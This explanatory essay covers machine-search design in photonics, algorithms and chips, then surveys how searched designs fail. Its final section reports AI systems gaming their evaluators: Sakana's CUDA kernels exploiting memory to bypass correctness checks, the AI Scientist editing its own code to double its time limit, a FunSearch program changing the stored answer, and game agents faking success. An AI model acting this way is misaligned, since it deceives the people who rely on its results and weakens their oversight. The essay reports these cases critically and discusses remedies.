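Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse-designed silicon nitride nanophotonics*, made three kinds of part for chips that carry light instead of electric current: a wavelength multiplexer, which sorts light by colour; a mode multiplexer, which sorts light by the pattern it forms across the waveguide, the narrow channel that carries it; and a mirror. Conventional silicon nitride multiplexers often place waveguides side by side for hundreds of micrometres so that light gradually leaks from one to the other.

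The new parts came from gradient-based inverse design. Piggott, Lu and colleagues had already used inverse design in *Inverse design and implementation of a wavelength demultiplexing grating coupler* (2014) to make a grating that sends two wavelengths of infrared light into separate waveguides. Bi and colleagues started with a small rectangle to be filled with silicon nitride and glass. Their simulations divided it into 40-nanometre squares, so even the smallest part, 5 micrometres on each side, had 15,625 squares.

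To design a mode multiplexer, the computer sends simulated light into the rectangle and calculates how much power reaches the correct output. It then computes the gradient of that power and uses it to adjust the whole pattern. At every step, a filter removes details too difficult to manufacture. The smallest features allowed were 80 to 100 nanometres wide, and the researchers also limited how sharply edges could curve. After about 200 steps, they checked the result in a full three-dimensional simulation and removed any remaining fragile details by hand.

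The mirror also took 200 steps, with reflection tested at four wavelengths. If each step needed two simulations per wavelength, as the adjoint method requires, the whole search took about 1,600 simulations. The antenna search for the communications satellite used up to 25 million simulations. The mirror needed far fewer because each pair of simulations gives a gradient, which shows how to improve thousands of points at once.

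The team built all the parts. In the table below, a loss of 2 decibels means 37% of the light is lost, and crosstalk of −10 decibels means the stray light is a tenth as strong as the wanted light.

| Part | Size (micrometres) | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength multiplexer, widely spaced colours | 5 × 5 | 2 dB loss; −8 dB crosstalk | 1.9 dB loss; −7 and −3 dB crosstalk |
| Wavelength multiplexer, closely spaced colours | 8 × 8 | 1 dB loss; −19 and −17 dB crosstalk | 1.5 dB loss; −11 dB crosstalk |
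| Small mode multiplexer | 8 × 8 | up to 4 dB loss; −18 dB crosstalk at best | about 2 dB loss; −18 dB crosstalk at best |
| Large mode multiplexer | 15 × 10 | under 1 dB loss; −17 dB crosstalk | about 2 dB loss; −17 dB crosstalk at best |
| Mirror | 11 × 2.8 | over 92% reflected | over 97% on average, 98.5% at best |

The smallest part did worst, with stray light in one of its two channels about half as strong as the wanted light. Bi and colleagues attribute this to manufacturing defects such as sloping walls and gaps that didn't fill properly. They report in their introduction that crosstalk is below −10 decibels for both kinds of multiplexer, but this part doesn't achieve that. The small mode multiplexer's crosstalk varies by 15 decibels across the band they tested, compared with 1 decibel for the larger version, so it works well only near certain frequencies.

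Nobody measured the mirror's 98.5% directly. The researchers put two mirrors at the ends of a waveguide and measured the finesse, which describes how sharply the pair selects particular frequencies. For two identical mirrors with reflectivity $R$ and no other losses,

$$\mathcal F=\frac{\pi\sqrt R}{1-R}$$

The best finesse was 162, which gives a mirror reflectivity of about 98.1% if the mirrors cause all the loss. Bi and colleagues used ring-shaped resonators on the same chip to estimate how much of the loss came from the waveguide. Accounting for that loss raised their reflectivity estimate to 98.5%.

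The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Beyond Human Intuition* (2026) announces three components "up to 500 times smaller" than conventional designs. A release from Harvard's engineering school, Harvard SEAS, leaves out the "up to", but the paper's figures vary by component. The mode multiplexers are about 500 times smaller, and the wavelength multiplexers are 50 to 300 times smaller. The paper's main text gives no such figure for the mirror, though it mentions a comparison with conventional reflectors 400 micrometres long, about 36 times the length of the new one.

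These factors compare the new parts with representative published devices on area alone, but engineers also care about loss. Light passing through five parts that each lose 2 decibels would arrive with a tenth of its power. The saving in space may be worth that on a crowded chip, but a larger part with lower loss could easily be better on a chip that handles very faint light. *Inverse design of nanophotonic devices enabled by optimization algorithms and deep learning* also shows that there are several conventional ways to separate colours, so the size of the reduction depends partly on which one we choose for comparison.

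### Did the optical search learn anything?

Live Science's *Beyond human intuition* credits the optical designs to "AI", but the method followed gradients through a simulation of the physics. Optics & Photonics News' *Unlocking More Compact Photonic Components* more accurately calls it iterative, gradient-based optimisation. This was not learned search, because no trained model proposed designs or predicted their scores. NASA's search was not learned either, since it used plain evolution. Of the three systems, only Princeton's learned from examples.

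*Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* notes that classical inverse design typically loses the information it gathers while searching for a design. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Metasurfaces Spanning Multidimensional Light Field Control and Free Space Computing* adds that numerical optimisation in general has to start again for each new target, while a trained network can be used repeatedly. The Max Planck optimiser, for example, would be no better at designing a mirror after it had designed a hundred others.

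The researchers could get better at deciding what the search should look for, though, while still using it to find the shape. For the large mode multiplexer, they wrote a custom algorithm that penalised uneven crosstalk more heavily, which helped produce a part that works across the whole band. NASA's team similarly gave up branches after finding them hard to build.

Optimisation without learning can also produce strange-looking designs. In a statement quoted by Live Science, Toby Bi, the optical paper's first author, said that the optimisation often finds a structure "no human would have drawn". A gradient search can do this because it adjusts thousands of points without requiring them to form a familiar component. The concern about relying on designs that people don't understand therefore also applies to ordinary optimisation, which engineers were using long before the current generation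 of AI.

### How well do the comparisons hold up?

NASA's comparison is the most convincing of the three. The evolved and conventional antennas were meant for the same mission, and the team measured them on the same mock-up. The improvement was also large. The evolved design was 93% efficient and the conventional one 38%, so the evolved design radiated almost two and a half times as much of the supplied power. The comparison's main weakness is that the baseline was only one contractor's attempt.

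Princeton's amplifiers are compared with a stronger baseline, since they are claimed to outperform the best silicon circuits anyone has made. But they differ from those circuits in more than their metal patterns. The optical parts have the weakest baseline for performance because the headline comparison covers only size, though a better choice of conventional part seems unlikely to account for a several-hundredfold difference in size.

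None of these comparisons uses the fairest baseline, which is the best design found by an equally thorough search limited to designs that engineers can analyse. The antenna would be a good case for this comparison, because a helix has only a few dimensions to vary and a modern computer could try a great many combinations.

All three cases also favour search because a simulator can usually predict how the device will behave before anyone builds it. Antennas, radio chips and optical parts all obey Maxwell's equations, the well-established laws of electricity and magnetism. Even so, the smallest optical part performed noticeably worse when built than in simulation. In fields with less accurate simulators, a good simulated score is much weaker evidence that a design will work.

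## Has machine search beaten experts at writing algorithms and circuits?

Machine search has beaten experts at writing some algorithms and circuits, mostly where a computer can score each attempt quickly and reliably. It has found a new way to multiply small matrices, better rules for managing a processor's memory, and smaller arithmetic circuits that are now used in an AI chip. Most gains over careful human work are between about 1% and 15%. People still chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and guided much of the search.

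Algorithms and digital circuits suit search even better than antennas do. A computer can run a program and time it, or prove that two circuits give the same output for every input, whereas a simulator only approximates how a real antenna will behave.

### How AlphaEvolve rewrites programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which language models write the variations. As Novikov and colleagues describe it, the search goes as follows:

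1. A person supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluation function $h$, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. The software picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any equations or papers the person wants to include.
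4. A language model replies with edits. Each edit gives a passage of code to find and new code to replace it.
5. The software applies the edits, scores the new program with $h$, and stores it in the database if it looks promising. Then it returns to step 2.

A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a language model can make changes a programmer might try, and its prompt contains evidence of what has worked so far. In one example, the program trains an image classifier, and the model proposes adding layers and changing the training method.

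AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a slower, more capable one to produce occasional better ones. It can give every new program a small, easy test and save the more demanding tests for programs that pass. FunSearch, its predecessor, evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of replies from a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of replies, so its users can spend about 100 hours of computing on scoring a single program.

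The program that AlphaEvolve evolves can be the answer itself, a recipe for constructing the answer, or another program that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that recipes work better for highly symmetric answers and search programs work better for less symmetric ones. AlphaEvolve's best-known result, on 4×4 matrices, came from a search program it had evolved.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis is impressed by the range of problems AlphaEvolve can handle. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he contrasts it with AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system for matrix multiplication that the company could not extend to other problems. But AlphaEvolve works only if a computer can score its solutions, so it could not have run the search for a better cookie.

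### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 4×4 matrices by the schoolbook method, we combine each row of the first with each column of the second. Each combination takes four multiplications and three additions and gives one entry of the answer. The answer has 16 entries, so the method takes 64 multiplications in total.

It is often possible to save a multiplication by doing more additions. For example, the product of two complex numbers is

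$$(a+bi)(c+di)=(ac-bd)+(ad+bc)i$$

This seems to need four multiplications. But $ad+bc$ equals $(a+b)(c+d)-ac-bd$, so three are enough: $ac$, $bd$ and $(a+b)(c+d)$.

In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen published a similar trick for 2×2 matrices, which take eight multiplications by the schoolbook method. His method uses seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_2&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}\\
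m_3&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_4&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & m_6&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_7&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})
\end{aligned}$$

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries of the answer:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11}&=m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12}&=m_3+m_5\\
c_{21}&=m_2+m_4 & c_{22}&=m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

The top right entry is the easiest to check. Multiplying out $m_3+m_5$ gives $a_{11}b_{12}-a_{11}b_{22}+a_{11}b_{22}+a_{12}b_{22}$. The middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct answer, $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$.

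A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such grids using seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications by the same method, for a total of 49. The method works on blocks because every product in it keeps the $a$ terms on the left and the $b$ terms on the right, and order matters when multiplying matrices, unlike ordinary numbers.

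AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 scalar multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

Such a result is easy to verify, although it was hard to find. Each of the 48 multiplications combines a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries with a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are these three sets of weights, the method is correct when

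$$\sum_{r=1}^{48}u_{ir}\,v_{jr}\,w_{kr}=T_{ijk}\qquad\text{for all } i,j,k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } 16$$

Here, $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if entry $i$ of the first matrix times entry $j$ of the second belongs in entry $k$ of the answer, and 0 otherwise. That makes 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly, so nobody has to trust AlphaEvolve or understand how it found the weights.

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels of 4×4 blocks, so the number of multiplications falls by about 12%, from $49^6$ to $48^6$. That count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data.

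Davis doubts that the result is useful, mainly because, as he reads the paper, some of the 48 multiplications involve complex numbers even when both matrices contain only real ones. A complex multiplication takes three real multiplications, so the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, more than Strassen's 49. He thinks it might save time in long, high-precision calculations with complex matrices, but considers these fairly rare. He also notes that it doesn't set a theoretical record for very large matrices. The number of operations it needs grows with matrix size $n$ roughly as $n^{2.79}$, while the best known methods, which are completely impractical, achieve about $n^{2.37}$.

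In June 2025, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic used the problem's symmetries to transform AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only rational weights, not complex ones, and still takes 48 multiplications. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2, including the real numbers, so Davis's objection about real matrices doesn't apply to it.

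A much older trick also reaches 48 for ordinary numbers. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd pointed out that

$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2=(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)-x_1x_2-y_1y_2$$

With this identity, each of the 16 entries needs only two multiplications of its own, or 32 in total. The correction terms are the same along a whole row or column, so they add only 8 multiplications for the rows and 8 for the columns. But the identity assumes that $x_2y_2=y_2x_2$, so it fails for blocks, and we can't use it repeatedly to speed up multiplying large matrices.

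| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Numbers it works for | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | Any | Yes |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | Any whose order doesn't matter | No |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex | Yes |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) | 48 | Any that allow division by 2 | Yes |

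The claim of a first improvement in 56 years holds only for methods that work on blocks, and only outside the special arithmetic that AlphaTensor used. Still, a general-purpose tool found something that mathematicians had missed in a problem they had known about for decades, and mathematicians then understood it well enough to improve it within weeks.

### More than fifty mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The aim in each was to construct something with better properties than any known example. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of the problems, beat it in about 20%, and fell short in the rest. Some of the constructions it matched may already be the best possible.

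Davis counts 13 improvements: seven in elementary geometry, five in real analysis and one in combinatorics. The most publicised concerns the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions, the answer is 12, but nobody proved it until 1953. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

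Mathematicians have proved that the answer in 11 dimensions is at most 868, so the extra sphere closes about 0.4% of the gap between 592 and that limit. Davis finds the two papers that reached 592 more interesting. One is a general study of geometric symmetry that covers the 11-dimensional case in a single paragraph of its 26 pages. The other extended a standard optimisation method and improved the known values in dimensions 11 to 23. Although 593 is a better answer to the question, mathematicians can build more on a method that works in many dimensions. Davis stresses that he isn't a mathematician and that experts might judge the result differently.

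His complaint about missing information is stronger. When he wrote, Google DeepMind had published the statements of only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve improved. He also wanted to know how much computing and human time each result took, and how many settings people tried. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and finding good ones for a new problem may take experience and experimentation. If experts spent weeks adjusting it for one problem, they would deserve more credit for the result than the phrase "AlphaEvolve found" suggests.

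He criticizes the publicity more harshly. The paper has "scientific" discovery in its title, but its successes are in mathematics and computing. A headline in *Nature* called the system "general-purpose", but it can handle only problems whose answers a computer can score.

### Making programs run faster

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers, where one task was to speed up the large matrix multiplications involved in training language models. A processor has a small amount of fast memory and a lot of slow memory, so programmers cut big matrices into square tiles that fit in the fast memory and multiply those. Choosing the best tile size is difficult.

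To multiply two $n \times n$ matrices using tiles of width $t$, the processor has to load about $2n^3/t$ numbers from slow memory. If $n$ is 8,192, that is about 17 billion numbers with tiles 64 wide and half as many with tiles 128 wide. But the wider tiles take up four times as much fast memory, and they don't divide evenly into matrices whose dimensions aren't multiples of 128. The best width depends on the shape of the matrices and on the processor, so a search that can time each option is well suited to finding it.

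According to Davis, the improved tiling cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1%. He also lists speed-ups of 32% and 15% for other computations. He calls the practical results impressive but says Google hasn't given enough detail for him to judge them fully. AlphaEvolve also improved a scheduling rule for Google's data centres and simplified an arithmetic circuit in its AI chips.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have applied the same framework to processor design. Their system, ArchAgent, searches for cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor that holds data the processor is likely to need again. When the cache is full, the replacement policy determines which data to remove.

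Throwing out whatever the processor has gone longest without using is a natural policy, but it can fail when a program cycles through more items than the cache holds. Suppose the cache holds three items and a program repeatedly uses A, B, C and D in that order. When the program first needs D, the cache contains A, B and C. The policy throws out A, which the program needs next, then throws out B to make room for A, and so on, so the cache never contains the next item needed. Throwing out the most recently used item instead would keep the needed item in the cache two times in three once the cache had filled, but it would do badly with programs that keep returning to the same few items. Real programs mix many patterns, so choosing what to throw out requires guessing which pattern the program is following.

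Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that ArchAgent took two days to produce a policy that completed 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the previous best, tested on recordings of Google's own workloads on multi-core processors. On SPEC06, a set of single-core tests that researchers had already worked on heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Although the tests differ, the results suggest that search gains less where experts have already worked hard.

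Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware that the project was a "first sign of life" for language models designing new logic instead of adjusting existing settings. But he said, "There is still a lot of human guidance". People came up with new ideas and directed the model, which worked out the details of the policies. ArchAgent's 5.3% gain was therefore achieved by experts using machine search, compared with earlier experts who worked without it. It isn't clear how well the search would have done alone.

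### Smaller circuits in a working AI chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a chip for running trained language models. OpenAI designed the overall system, and Broadcom helped mainly with physical design and manufacturing. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes the models' contribution and gives the most detailed figures so far for circuits found by machine search in a manufactured chip.

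Engineers make most digital circuits from standard cells, which are small ready-made pieces such as a gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. They use a hardware language to describe what a circuit should do, and software turns the description into cells. A better description of the same calculation can need fewer cells, leaving room for more circuits on the chip.

OpenAI's models tried different logic for the chip's adders and multipliers and changed how calculations were divided into stages. A chip performs a long calculation a bit like an assembly line, storing partial results between stages. If 200 bits pass between two stages, the circuit has to store all 200. Moving some of the work from one stage to the other might reduce that to 120, so the circuit would need less storage and still give the same answer.

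One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also saved about 15%, with no change in speed. Across the project, the team estimates that changes proposed by models reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which performs many calculations in parallel, and by about 10% in the matrix unit. If those two units held a third of the chip's cells, the total saving would be about 4%. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that OpenAI also presented the 10% figure at Hot Chips, an industry conference, as a saving over a design that people had optimised.

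OpenAI says the changes were "silicon proven" when the first chips came back from the factory. This is good evidence that the new circuits work, but it doesn't confirm the savings in area. Nobody manufactured a second Jalapeño with the original circuits, so the 13% and 10% remain OpenAI's own estimates.

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe visiting OpenAI's laboratory and running their own benchmark on the finished chip. On several leading open models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. But as with Princeton's amplifiers, testing the whole device can't show how much the search contributed.

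The first version of the chip also left plenty of room for improvement, even though its multipliers were well optimised. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* says a revised version reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt. The article suggests that the original design may have had oversights, though nobody outside the project can say whether people or models were responsible.

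Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, gives the engineers much of the credit. "We didn't replace our engineers", he told Tom's Hardware, describing a small team that became much more productive. Before sending the design to be manufactured, the team ran the industry's standard checks on timing and signal quality, which Ho said had no real alternative.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* that he doesn't think any of the optimisations were beyond human designers. When experts looked at one, they would say, "Yeah, this was on my list", but it might have taken them another month to reach it. If that is typical, the models mainly saved time. An expert who had already thought of a change presumably knows why it works, which makes these circuits less worrying to depend on than the Princeton radio chips, whose structures people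 struggle to explain.

OpenAI also used its models to write software for Jalapeño. On one test of attention, a central calculation in language models, performance rose from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours, Infobae reports. That is nearly 290 times faster, but 0.31% is a very weak baseline. The final figure is more impressive, because no program written by a person or a machine could have run more than about 12% faster on that chip.

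### AMD's processors

OpenAI has since worked with the chipmaker AMD. It reports improvements of up to 14% over heavily optimised designs for circuits in AMD's flagship graphics processor. This figure combines power, performance and area, so it isn't comparable with the reductions in area on Jalapeño. OpenAI also says that AMD confirmed gains of less than 10% on important parts of an upcoming central processor.

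The model rewrote the code that describes the circuits, then used tools from the design-software company Synopsys to verify that each new circuit behaved like the old one. Software for checking that two circuits are equivalent usually reasons about their logic, because testing every input can take too long. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years. If the old circuit was correct, engineers can safely accept a rewritten circuit that passes this kind of check before they have worked out why it is smaller.

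AMD's involvement makes these results more convincing than a test by OpenAI alone, because AMD would suffer if the circuits failed. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing and is keeping others for later products. But all the published figures come from OpenAI, and sending a design for manufacturing does not test the finished chip. It is also unclear whether OpenAI used ordinary GPT models or specially modified ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*.

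OpenAI says the work achieved about a year of progress in less than five months. Like Brockman's statement, this is about speed, and AMD's engineers might eventually have found many of the same improvements.

### Designing a processor from scratch

OpenAI also tested five models on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, the models had to make the original design faster. In the other, they had to design the core from written requirements and templates showing how it connects to the rest of the system.

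The objective was throughput, the number of instructions a core completes per second. This matters because a change can let a core finish more instructions per clock cycle but make each cycle longer. A core that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 400 million cycles a second manages 200 million instructions a second. Raising the first number to 0.6 is no help if the clock slows to 300 million cycles, because the total falls to 180 million. OpenAI estimated throughput as

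$$f_{\max}\times\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\text{IPC}_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the estimated maximum clock frequency and $\text{IPC}_i$ is the number of instructions per cycle on test program $i$. The models didn't see the test programs, so they couldn't tailor a core to them. A design scored zero if it gave wrong outputs in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area.

The evaluation covered 9,881 scored runs. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores, with about 112,000 tokens of text per run. All five models scored higher when they designed a core from the requirements than when they tried to improve the original.

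The models may have done better because they had no human designs to hold them back, much as people have more ideas when they haven't seen an example. But the written requirements also let the models leave out features that the original cores had, such as performance counters and some additional instructions, which OpenAI acknowledges could explain part of the advantage. To make the test more like real chip design, OpenAI suggests requiring those features, setting a tighter limit on area and checking the timing after a more realistic layout step.

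The scores are also a poor guide to whether the models beat the cores' human designers. OpenAI gave a score of 1.0 to the fastest design it observed for each core, so the scores mainly compare the models with one another. PicoRV32's designers wanted a compact core, and a design ten times the size could easily be faster without being better for the same job. The averages also include failed designs, so a model whose designs always score 0.5 gets the same average as one whose designs score 1.0 half the time and fail the other half. An engineer who can discard the failures would much prefer the second model.

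Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, told Tom's Hardware that people who ask a model for the "best" chip without defining the word precisely "will play whack-a-mole". The missing performance counters are a mild example, since engineers use them to find out why a program runs slowly, but a core without them scored no worse in OpenAI's test.

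## How do searched designs go wrong?

Searched designs go wrong in three main ways. Some score well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the job. Others are decent designs whose scores are too high because they got lucky in testing. And some pass every test legitimately, then fail in conditions nobody tested. Each problem needs a different remedy. Repeating a test corrects for luck but doesn't fix a flaw in the test, and even a flawless test can't reveal failures in conditions it leaves out.

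### The oscillator that was a radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, like the one that keeps time in a quartz watch. Engineers usually set its speed with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains away. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports the results.

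Layzell plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches. For each candidate, a computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 readings over the next 2 milliseconds. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave evolution nothing to improve. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added points for a steady signal near the target:

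$$\text{score}=a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}}-\left|f_{\text{target}}-f\right|\right)$$

Here, $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency and $k$ is a constant. The ratio of the lowest frequency reading to the highest is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an unsteady one. Signals at or below 60 cycles per second scored only $a$, because British mains electricity hums at 50 and Layzell didn't want to mistake the hum for oscillation.

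Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but on an oscilloscope the researchers saw only a faint signal whose frequency kept jumping. These circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Layzell had guarded against one stray signal in the room but missed another. His test also lasted only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and a radio signal could look steady for that long. A longer test would probably have exposed the problem, as would switching off the computers, but repeating the same test in the same room might not have.

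Dharna and colleagues retell the story as if the radio were the outcome of the whole experiment. The original account is more encouraging, because half the runs produced the oscillators Layzell wanted. But it is also more worrying in one respect, because the scores alone didn't separate the oscillators from the radios and someone had to inspect the circuits.

### Fast programs that skipped the work

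A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on Nvidia's graphics processors. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a software library whose ready-made kernels are convenient but not always the fastest for a particular calculation. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that writes faster ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate a PyTorch calculation into a kernel, which an evolutionary search then rewrites to make it faster. An evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and times it.

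The company tried this on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. It reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186. On a few tasks, it reported speed-ups of 50 times or more.

Outsiders who tested the kernels couldn't reproduce the speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Within days, Sakana AI admitted that the search had found a way to exploit the evaluator's memory, which allowed some kernels to avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) said the system had "marked its own homework". The company's statement, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, credits readers with finding the problem, apologises, and promises a revised paper.

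A memory exploit can be simple. Suppose the evaluator calculates the right answer and then releases the memory that held it. A kernel that allocates memory and computes nothing may receive the same block, with the right answer still in it. It would then pass the check while running for almost no time.

The company's chief executive, David Ha, later gave a much lower estimate. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, relaying a Nikkei Asia report, quotes him as saying the improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or at most a doubling of speed.

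The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested an updated version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after the researchers excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch.

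Many of the loopholes were in the tasks. A kernel that returned only zeros could pass some tasks because every correct output was smaller than the error the evaluator allowed. Other tasks gave nearly the same output for different inputs, so a kernel could skip most of the calculation. Each task used only one size of input, so a kernel could pass without working on any other size.

A few fake results can badly distort an average. If 99 kernels are 1.5 times faster than the baseline and one appears to be 100 times faster, the average is about 2.5, but the median is still 1.5. Sakana's original median was therefore much less misleading than its largest reported speed-ups, and modest speed-ups survived the correction. On the revised set of tests, which uses varied inputs and several ways of measuring time, the search found kernels up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch's.

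Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, from the makers of the benchmark, warns that new exploits keep appearing after old ones have been patched, and that they are often harder to detect. It recommends inspecting any kernel with a high score and comparing its speed with what the hardware can physically do. If a task needs $W$ arithmetic operations and has to move $B$ bytes, and the chip can manage at most $P$ operations and $M$ bytes per second, then the time $t$ must satisfy

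$$t\ge\max\left(\frac{W}{P},\frac{B}{M}\right)$$

A processor that moves 3.3 trillion bytes a second needs at least 0.3 milliseconds to read a billion bytes, so a kernel that finishes sooner can't have read all of an input that size. Checking run times against this limit would have caught some of the most extreme results, but it can't catch a kernel that skips required work and still runs at a believable speed.

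Lange and Sun's team also used language models to check kernels for faults before running slower tests on real hardware. The models judged 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error, on small sets where guessing would have been right half the time. That is accurate enough to save time, but the hardware tests are still needed.

Dharna and colleagues describe similar behaviour in the AI Scientist, an earlier project involving Sakana. The system ran machine-learning experiments with a two-hour time limit. When one experiment hit the limit, the system edited its own code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

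### Do stronger searches find more loopholes?

*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers. Some describe real discoveries, such as an arrangement of optical parts that produced a quantum state the programmer had thought impossible with the equipment allowed. Many others describe systems exploiting loopholes. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the same optimisation produces both, and that adding language models makes the loopholes worse.

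One example comes from NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon. Researchers wanted an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who is somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. They gave the agent extra rewards based on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent was scored as successful in 40% of games, far more often than they had expected, without ever leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen change its appearance at each step. Sooner or later, a nearby monster would look like the Oracle, and the evaluator would count this as success.

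Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more of the game and so encounter rarer rules.

Even a random search can exploit a bug if it tries enough designs. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it an unbeatable score. A search that tries 100 random designs has about a 1% chance of triggering the bug. A search that tries a million will trigger it about 100 times, and the winning design will almost certainly owe its score to the bug.

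Searches that write programs can go wrong in another way, because a program, unlike an antenna design, may be able to interfere with the software that scores it. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, checked its programs against a correct answer stored in memory. Alex Novikov, who worked on both systems, told Dharna and colleagues that one program found that answer and changed it to something easier to match.

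A search can also exploit errors in a surrogate model. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player sometimes moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever firing. This worked only because the network's predictions were wrong in situations unlike its training examples, and it would have failed in the real game. A search for antennas could go wrong in the same way if it finds layouts unlike any the surrogate was trained on. This is one reason to simulate the winning design in full before building it.

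Skill at the intended task can also protect against cheating, at least where doing the task properly earns more reward in the end. Researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft by imitating videos of people and then rewarding it for obtaining useful items. It discovered that clicking on a recipe and quickly closing the window made the item appear without being crafted. The item was useless, but the evaluator counted it. A second agent, which had imitated only the opening minutes of games, when people properly make their first tools, didn't use this trick. Real tools lead to bigger rewards later, so an agent that already knows how to make them has less to gain from faking them.

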